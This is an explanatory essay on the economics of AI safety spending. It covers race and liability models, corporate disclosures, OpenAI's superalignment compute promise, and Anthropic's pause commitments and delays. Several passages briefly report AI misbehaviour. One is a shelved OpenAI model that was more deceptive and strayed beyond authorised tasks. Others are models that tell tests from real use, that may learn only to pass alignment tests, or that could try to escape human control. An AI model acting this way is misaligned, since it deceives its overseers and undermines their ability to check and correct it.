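Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

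Suppose that a company's profits grow by 40% a year when it develops at full speed, and fall by 20% a year when its rival does. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, so a company that wants to avoid all risk must also go at half speed. If both race instead, each gains an extra 10 percentage points of profit growth a year (half of 40 minus 20). Assume for simplicity that the risk of disaster is constant once a company gets ahead of safety knowledge. There are then three possibilities:

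| Risk of disaster while racing (% a year) | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Race, because the extra profit outweighs the risk |
| 10 to 20 | Race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20 | Hold back, since always racing no longer pays even against a rival that always does |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off holding back, and they could do so without a government. Each could keep to the safe speed as long as the other did, and race forever after any breach. The threat of a permanent race works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If companies keep new models secret until release, one can build a lead before the other reacts, and a long enough delay can make cooperation impossible.

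Secrecy is therefore harmful in this model, but it makes teams more careful in the 2013 model. The later model's assumption seems to fit the AI industry better, where companies release AI systems every few months and watch each other closely.

If the risk grows as AI models get further ahead of safety knowledge, a company that puts more weight on future profits has more reason to hold back. Shareholders who accept a lower return effectively make a company give future profits more weight, so their trust could lead to more caution. But this economic model assumes that development costs nothing, so it leaves out the possibility that a company would use cheap money to buy more chips and race harder. Faster safety research also helps, because companies give up less growth by staying safe. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the example would fall from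 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh also count only the companies' lost profits. If companies cared about other people's losses too, they would be more willing to hold back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of AI companies' haste comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring the danger to others. In the model, three companies are about to develop AI that can automate AI research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out all three. Each company considers only its own loss, which is a third of the industry's.

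A company that owned the whole industry and discounted future profits by 0.25% a month would accept a month's delay if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. (The hazard is close to a probability when risks are small.) A company that counts only a third of the loss would want a reduction of at least 0.75 points. But a month's delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 points at the speed Gan assumes for the race. A company that cared only about the delay and the hazard would therefore slow down, so the desire to arrive first must explain why it doesn't.

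In the main scenario, the three companies finish the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint interests would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. Making every company devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance only to 53.6%. If these estimates are even roughly right, the most valuable form of safety spending is the revenue a company gives up by going slower. The gain is much smaller if only one company slows down, because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

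This is also Gan's objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that companies put half their compute into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of contest would produce that result. The companies' payoffs also leave out customers, so the model provides no evidence on whether customers reward safety.

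### Buyers who pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a more optimistic economic model, in which customers are central. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or customers. The provider loses nothing directly but still has a reason to prevent the accident.

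The provider first decides how much safety work to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add safety work of their own and compete for travellers. To find out what the provider will do, it helps to start with the agencies. An agency's cost per sale is:

cost per sale = a + b ÷ (total safety)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety, and β measures how quickly extra safety work reduces accidents. Total safety combines the agency's work with the provider's, which counts for less because it is less specific to the agency's business. If A is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, the agency wants to minimise:

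A × b ÷ (total safety)^β + price of safety × total safety

It should keep adding safety until the next unit would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. Setting the two equal gives:

total safety = (β × A × b ÷ price of safety)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

For example, if β is 1, A × b is $4 million and a unit of safety costs $10,000, the agency wants the square root of 400, or 20 units. It then loses $200,000 to accidents, and the 20 units cost another $200,000.

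Any safety the provider supplies saves the agencies some of this money, so they will pay more for the model. How much more depends on bargaining power. Suppose an improvement is worth $100,000 to each of ten agencies, and the provider can capture half of the benefit through a flat subscription fee. The provider earns an extra $500,000, so it will make the improvement only if it costs less than that. It would not make an improvement that cost $700,000, although the agencies together value it at $1 million. The agencies would gladly share the cost, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

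The provider captures less of the benefit of safety work if it charges per token rather than a flat fee, because a higher price per token raises the agency's cost per sale and so reduces its use of the AI. Flat fees therefore lead to more safety work in this economic model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based charges, which give it a weaker incentive to do safety work than flat fees would.

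Competition among agencies increases their own demand for safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. With five agencies selling similar services (0.8, where 1 means identical), each would choose about 1.9 times as much safety as would maximise their combined profits.

More competition doesn't always produce more safety, however. Each agency also earns less when it has more rivals, so a reduction in accidents is worth less to it. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety each one wants by about 20%. The provider's incentive grows with the number of agencies, because a single improvement can earn it higher fees from all of them. With enough agencies, the provider may do so much safety work that the agencies stop doing any themselves.

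### Audits, fines and subsidies

Regulators can raise safety in this model, but a weak rule may achieve nothing. Suppose each agency wants 20 units of safety and the provider's work already supplies five of them:

| Policy | Total safety (units) | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20 | – |
| Audit requires 12 units from the provider | 20 | The provider does more and agencies do less |
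| Audit requires 30 units from the provider | 30 | The provider bears the direct cost |
| Finished chatbots must have 25 units | 25 | Agencies or the provider do more |
| Fines double the penalty for imperfect safety | 28 | Companies' profits fall |
| Subsidy halves the price of agencies' safety work | 28 | Taxpayers pay |

The weaker audit could still be useful, since the provider can do the work once for everybody. Very strict audits or fines could drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies not to use AI. Subsidies avoid this problem but require public money.

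Making the provider legally responsible for accidents may also improve safety less than expected. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to match and safety would stay the same. Additional liability would increase safety if the accidents were mostly preventable. Otherwise, it could reduce profits so much that companies invested less.

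These results depend on buyers bearing the cost of accidents. The travel agencies have no reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders unless somebody fines them. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that safety work never makes the AI less useful, which is almost the opposite of what the race model assumes.

When the economic model is extended from one provider to several, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, as long as buyers find it costly to switch. That condition may not hold, since many businesses already use both Anthropic and OpenAI. If agencies could download an AI model and run it themselves, total safety would generally be lower, because no provider would be improving it for all of them.

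The agencies also have to know how safe the model is before they agree on a fee, because a provider can't charge extra for precautions its customers don't know about.

### Reputation as an asset

When customers can't check quality before they buy, a company's reputation can take the place of inspection. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why a company might keep a promise that no court could enforce. Customers pay a price above the cost of production, and the extra profit continues only while they believe in the company's quality. Cheating saves money once but puts all the later profit at risk. Allowing for the possibility that nobody finds out, the company protects quality if:

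chance of discovery × (yearly extra profit ÷ cost of capital) > saving from cheating

Suppose customers' trust earns Larch an extra $50 million a year, and Larch could save $100 million by secretly skipping safety work. With a 10% cost of capital, its reputation is worth $500 million, so Larch would do the work if the chance of discovery was above 20%. If investors required a 25% return, its reputation would be worth only $200 million, and Larch would do the work only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

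A lower cost of capital therefore gives a company more to lose by cheating, which supports the idea that trust and safety reinforce each other. Conversely, a company that expects to run out of money next year has little to gain from a good reputation in ten years.

Customers are likely to discover faults that they meet in daily use, but they may never find out that Larch skipped a test of whether its model helps people make weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that customers struggle to evaluate AI safety and may care more about features. It contrasts AI with medicines, which companies must test extensively before regulators allow their sale. Even specialists find AI hard to check. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

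*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds to a race model the chance that a careless company gets caught and sells nothing. Companies share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose safety work costs 5% of the market's value and careless development is twice as fast. Two careful companies each earn 45%. If one becomes careless, it earns 67% unless it gets caught. Leaving aside any final prize or disaster, it earns more on average by becoming careless if the chance of getting caught is below about a third.

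A company's reputation may also depend on its competitors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warns share buyers about the consequences of a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even if its own models are not to blame. If customers can't tell developers apart, a careful company gets little protection from its own record, and a careless one passes part of the damage to its rivals. This would weaken each company's incentive to be careful alone but give all of them a reason to support rules that bind their competitors.

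### A company that can't pay for the harm it causes

Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. For example, a company might be worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it sold its shares, and have an AI that could cause $10 trillion of harm. If a safety programme lowered the probability of that harm by one percentage point, society's expected gain would be 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the shareholders would lose only their $1.5 trillion, so their expected gain would be 1% of that, or $15 billion.

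| Harm ($tn) | Society's gain ($bn) | Shareholders' gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 |

If the programme cost $40 billion, it would leave society $60 billion better off and the shareholders $25 billion worse off. A company that acted only in its shareholders' interests would not pay for it.

The table assumes that courts always make the company pay as much as it can. If victims could prove their case only half the time, and the company lost nothing otherwise, shareholders would gain just $7.5 billion from preventing the largest disaster. Smaller accidents, by contrast, may cost the company more in lost sales than they cost the victims. Profit-seeking companies might therefore spend generously to avoid embarrassing accidents and too little to avoid catastrophic ones.

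Some shareholders have more at stake than the company does. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of businesses would lose money on many of them in a $10 trillion disaster, so it might want Larch to be more careful than Larch's other owners do. At Anthropic, though, such a fund couldn't outvote the founders. The directors' duty to weigh the public's interests could also narrow the gap.

Shavell (1986) analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. People are "judgment-proof" when they can't pay the full amount a court might award against them. The threat of a lawsuit then gives them too little reason to take care. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since their premiums would partly cover losses that their victims would otherwise bear.

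Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could observe how careful a company was and charge careful companies less. That would be hard to arrange for the worst AI risks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. If a company had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, a premium covering only the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's yearly sales at their third-quarter pace.

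Insurance has already fallen short for much smaller amounts. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policies did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover somebody else's losses without a fixed limit. These promises can make the company more careful on behalf of those who receive them, but they don't increase the total it can pay.

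### How much should society spend?

If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to award or receive damages. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) therefore starts from what people would pay for their own survival. US government agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million, based partly on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

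Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones's model also allows for uncertainty about whether the spending would work, and it suggests that spending at least 1% of output each year could be justified even with no weight given to future generations.

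For the US, 1% would be roughly $300 billion a year, almost nine times what Anthropic would spend annually on its entire business at its pace in the first half of 2026. The estimate is a target for all of society, so no single company would have to pay the full amount. It also depends heavily on how much risk the money could remove, which nobody knows. If only $10 billion a year could be spent usefully on safety research, spending $300 billion on it would be wasteful, but slowing development might still be worth the lost output.

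The gap between private and social incentives doesn't depend on Jones's exact figure, because a company that captures only a small part of the benefit of survival will spend far less on safety than society would want.

### Debt, fixed payments and cash

Limited liability can also distort ordinary business decisions when a company is heavily in debt. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) pointed out that shareholders of an indebted company may favour risky projects, since they keep the gains while lenders bear part of the losses. Fixed commitments to pay for compute have much the same effect.

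Suppose Larch owes $600 million for compute. If it tests its new model carefully, it will earn $650 million before paying this bill. If it rushes the release, it has an equal chance of earning $1 billion or, after an accident, only $100 million. Rushing is the worse choice overall, with average earnings of $550 million. Yet it can be the better choice for shareholders:

| | Careful release ($m) | Rushed, succeeds ($m) | Rushed, fails ($m) | Rushed, average ($m) |
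|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before the compute bill | 650 | 1,000 | 100 | 550 |
| Shareholders' money if Larch has no savings | 50 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Shareholders' money if Larch has $1 billion saved | 1,050 | 1,400 | 500 | 950 |

If Larch has no savings, its shareholders get four times as much on average by rushing the release. If the release fails, Larch goes bankrupt and its suppliers lose $500 million. With $1 billion in the bank, Larch would have to pay the suppliers in full after a failure, so its shareholders would bear the whole loss and prefer the careful release.

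A struggling company may also turn down safety work that would pay for itself. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1977) showed that shareholders may refuse to fund a worthwhile investment if most of the benefit goes to lenders. If a $20 million test would save Larch's suppliers an expected $40 million but its shareholders only $10 million, the shareholders won't want to pay for it.

Lenders and suppliers can anticipate this and could require safety tests as a condition of the loan, or charge more to a company that refuses testing. They would do so mainly to protect their own money, though. The known terms of Anthropic's chip financing include no such condition. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like, because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy.

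Having plenty of cash makes a company more careful only if it could lose that cash. In the example, $1 billion of savings was enough to cover the worst outcome. The same savings would hardly affect a decision that risked $10 trillion of harm. A rich company can afford to delay a model, but it can also afford more chips, and it may spend its savings trying to be first if that is valuable enough.

Anthropic currently resembles the version of Larch with savings, though that could change if its growth stopped.

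### What each model predicts

Most of these models describe different risks, so several could be true of the same company. They conflict mainly over whether safety work slows a company down and whether rivals should know about each other's progress.

| Model | More safety spending or slower development when | Less safety spending or faster development when |
|---|---|---|
| Single race, by Armstrong and colleagues | The leader is far ahead, or rivals don't mind losing | A rival is close, losing is very costly, or teams know each other's capabilities |
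| Repeated choices of speed, by Fudenberg and Koh | Disaster is likely enough to threaten profits, companies are patient, and they can see each other's progress | The risk seems low, or companies can hide new models for a long time |
| Contest with shared danger, by Gan | A common rule limits every company's speed | Arriving first brings a large prize and each company ignores its rivals' losses |
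| Supply chain, by Tsoy | Buyers bear the cost of accidents and the provider can charge them for safety | Accidents hurt outsiders, or the provider has little bargaining power |
| Reputation, based on Klein and Leffler | Future profits are large, capital is cheap, and customers can discover poor safety | Customers can't observe safety, or the company may not survive long |
| Limited liability, based on Shavell | The company could pay for the harm, or insurers can monitor its precautions | Possible harm far exceeds the company's value |
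| Debt, based on Jensen and Meckling | Shareholders have enough of their own money at risk to bear the losses | Fixed payments are large and lenders or suppliers would bear the losses |

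## Records of safety spending: money, staff, compute and delay

Economic models can predict when a company will spend more on safety, but testing those predictions requires figures for actual spending, which the largest AI developers don't include in their accounts. Outsiders have to estimate the spending from staff counts, research papers, promises of compute, and the few occasions when a company held back a model.

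### What companies disclose

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility, but safety is not among the main cost categories in its accounts. A safety researcher's salary falls under staff, and the chips for their experiments fall under compute. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not to divide it by purpose.

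Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. The phrase could refer to people, money or compute, and it could mean 5% or 40%.

Less is known about the other large developers. OpenAI's reported research spending for 2025 is a single sum, and Google DeepMind's budget isn't public. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed their research compute, which shows that developers can give more detail.

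Companies publish much more about the results of safety work than about spending on it. These results include tests of new models, research papers and risk assessments. Anthropic's risk report for February to July 2026 is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the report. Readers can learn more about danger from such documents than from a budget, but only a budget published every year could show whether safety spending grows with revenue or shrinks when money is tight.

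### What counts as safety?

Much of the work that makes AI models safer also makes them easier to sell. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. If ignoring instructions earns a low score, the model becomes less likely to delete a customer's files against instructions, and may also become less likely to resist human control. The developer pays for the training once and can't say how much of the cost went towards serving customers rather than protecting other people.

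The measured share therefore depends on where someone draws the line. Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, spends $400 million a year on research, including the following work:

| Work counted as safety | Cost ($m) | Running total ($m) | Share of research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on loss of control and other catastrophes | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| Filters and monitoring against misuse | 20 | 40 | 10 |
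| Protecting the model from theft | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Training the model to be reliable and follow instructions | 80 | 140 | 35 |

Larch could honestly report that it spends 3% or 35% of its research budget on safety. If it divided by its total spending of $750 million instead, the 35% would become 19%.

A stricter definition would count only what a company spends beyond the amount that earns it the most profit. If Larch's $80 million of reliability training brings in $70 million of extra profit before the cost of the training, only $10 million counts as safety spending. This definition is the most relevant to whether the need for money crowds out safety, but applying it requires knowing what Larch would have done if it cared only about profit. It also excludes safety work that pays for itself, even if that work prevents many accidents.

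### Counting people and papers

Safety staff are easier to count than safety spending. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations working on AI safety and estimates how many people at each one do that work. It arrives at a total of about 600 full-time technical staff worldwide and another 500 in areas such as policy. The estimates are rough because companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams.

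Nolan reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. The November group alone equals about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide total of technical safety staff. The proportion is this high partly because Anthropic's figure includes people who protect models from theft and monitor their use, and probably also because of growth since 2025.

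The transfer looks much smaller next to Anthropic's budget. Anthropic's employees cost an average of about $1.2 million a year, so 100 of them cost $120 million, which is less than 1% of what the company spends on research. Specialists who train frontier models probably earn more than the average, and they also need chips, so the true cost is higher. Anthropic also had safety researchers before the transfer, but their number isn't public.

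By contrast, an older count of safety staff at OpenAI fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future, more powerful AI, and that only about 16 were left. This was one person's estimate, and it used a narrow definition of safety staff.

Safety's share of published research is another measure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them, or 12%, as being about safety or reliability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) puts safety's share of all AI publications at only 1% to 3%. The two samples differ, but including reliability also makes the first figure larger,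 as it does for Larch.

Published papers are a poor measure of safety spending, because one may require a single researcher with a laptop and another thousands of chips for a month. Companies also have good reasons not to publish how they protect their models from theft.

### One-third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Based on its accounts, Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026 was roughly $7.3 billion to $9.7 billion, if all staff costs count as research. A third of that would be $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion.

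Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have to find that much extra money. It could move chips and people from making models more capable to making them safer, which would also slow its work on capabilities. Supporters of the proposal may see that delay as an advantage, but Anthropic could lose customers if its rivals don't follow the same rule.

A minimum share would be easy to evade, though. Larch meets the target at 35% without changing anything, so long as it can count reliability training. A narrow definition could leave a company with more money for catastrophic risks than good projects to spend it on. Regulators would need a common definition and an auditor to apply it. They would have to look at compute as well as staff, because safety researchers can't do much with large models without enough chips.

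### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's superalignment team ran into this difficulty. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20%, over four years, of the compute the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute tripled each year, a team that received 20% of the company's chips at that time and kept them for four years would have seen its share fall to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

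In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute, according to people familiar with its work, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or most of the compute in the final year. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike, who had resigned a few days earlier, had publicly complained that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

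Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. The company said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. A reasonable argument for this is that a separate safety team may learn about decisions too late to influence them. But the change also left outsiders with no team whose compute they could compare with the promise.

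The episode supports the idea that commercial demand can crowd out safety work, since the superalignment team was competing for chips with ChatGPT's paying users. But OpenAI's capability researchers were also short of chips. Without records of each team's requests, outsiders can't tell whether safety researchers had a harder time getting chips than other researchers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

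A promise to pause training may cost a company a great deal, but only once the danger it describes arrives. In 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up.

Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now says it would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports, a published plan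 for future safety work, and approval by senior leaders before important steps.

Anthropic's argument is partly convincing, but its rivals could make the same argument, and then nobody would pause. The new condition is also easier to avoid than the old one, because a company can nearly always point to a competitor that might be ahead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is leading and how large the risk is. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that dropping fixed thresholds could let the danger build up gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

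According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took a similar position in its October prospectus, where it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and indicated that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Investors may have found that reassuring. Yet within weeks, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also says it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had little choice. A list of the occasions when Anthropic put its mission first, with the revenue lost each time, would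 help settle this.

### Anthropic delays its next model

The best-documented example is the November delay, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values, and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. Nolan adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

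Anthropic's existing models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out. The cost comes later, when the next model reaches customers six weeks after it otherwise would have. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells about $7.8 billion in six weeks. The loss then depends on how much the new model would have added to sales:

| Sales the new model would add (%) | Forgone sales ($bn) | Forgone profit after the cost of serving customers ($bn) |
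|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 2.7–3.3 |

The profit figures use margins of 70% to 85%. The table assumes that sales otherwise stay flat, that a late start delays the release by the same amount, and that the delay has no effect after those six weeks. The loss will be larger if sales keep growing, or if customers switch to a competitor and stay there. It could be close to zero if Anthropic catches up by training faster. Anthropic still pays rent on the chips it would have used, but it can use them for other research or to serve customers.

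The largest loss in the table is less than 2% of the money Anthropic had after its share sale, so the company could afford it. This fits the hypothesis that investment pays for safety, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had made the same choice when it was short of cash.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This decision could cost more than the previous one, and sooner, because a company that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training and starts losing sales immediately.

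A company may recover part of what it spends on safety by attracting recruits. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became more interested in that practice when they heard this. If so, safety can help a company hire researchers even where it doesn't win customers. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

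Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The transfer of more than 100 people makes a pure publicity exercise less likely, since they can no longer work on making models more capable. Still, a schedule from before the decision would be much better evidence of a delay than the announcement.

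### How much time does a delay buy?

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

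If the delay cost $1.6 billion in sales, each of the two or three extra days it gained cost between $500 million and $800 million, which is very poor value by that measure alone. But Anthropic's main purpose was to improve security and alignment before the run began. If the six weeks prevented the theft of the model, they could be worth far more than those extra days, a benefit the forecast doesn't measure.

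Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, the company won't use that model in research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Waiting to use a new model sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 50% faster. In a 14-day wait, researchers do as much with the old model as they could have done in about nine days with the new one, so the company loses about five days of research. The loss recurs with every generation, and the slower progress also delays later models.

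Lifland's estimates cover two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Automated AI research | Automated white-collar work | Superintelligence |
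|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

These are central estimates with wide margins of error, and they assume that developers keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits wouldn't provide that much time.

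Critics disagree about whether small steps are worth taking. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment as practice for longer waits but would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is harsher and compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

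### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

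OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited two to six and a half weeks longer for a new model, depending on the original release date. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI sells $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion in that time. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 20%, shelving the model cost OpenAI $300 million to $1 billion in revenue. OpenAI was still making large losses, so this is some evidence that a company can put safety ahead of income even when it needs the money.

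However, businesses that let an AI agent work on their files don't want it to deceive them or do things they haven't authorised. OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model, in which case shelving it was good business as well as good safety practice. The case would be a clearer test if the model had been dangerous only to people who weren't OpenAI's customers.

According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both companies reported that they had already slowed their reinforcement learning once that autumn to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. The cost of these slowdowns is hard to estimate without knowing how many chips stood idle and what the companies used the rest for.

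### Why spending is not proof of safety

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that knowing a company's safety budget would reveal little about how much its safety work reduces risk. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

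On this view, much of the safety of Anthropic's July models came from limits on what the models could do, rather than from safety spending. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on removing those limits. As its models improve, its safeguards will have to provide more of the protection, so the same safety budget could buy less safety each year.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but did neither.

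Money can also go into a safeguard that doesn't work as intended. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Any safety budget for that period would have included the cost of the filters. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it had more money for safety than ever.

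Anthropic's February report rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research "very low". METR (2026) found in May that the report didn't adequately support this rating. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of this kind, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

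Safety research is hard to evaluate. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A company can train a model until it passes every alignment test, but the model may only have learned to pass tests. A company could therefore report higher safety spending and better test scores while making little progress on safety.

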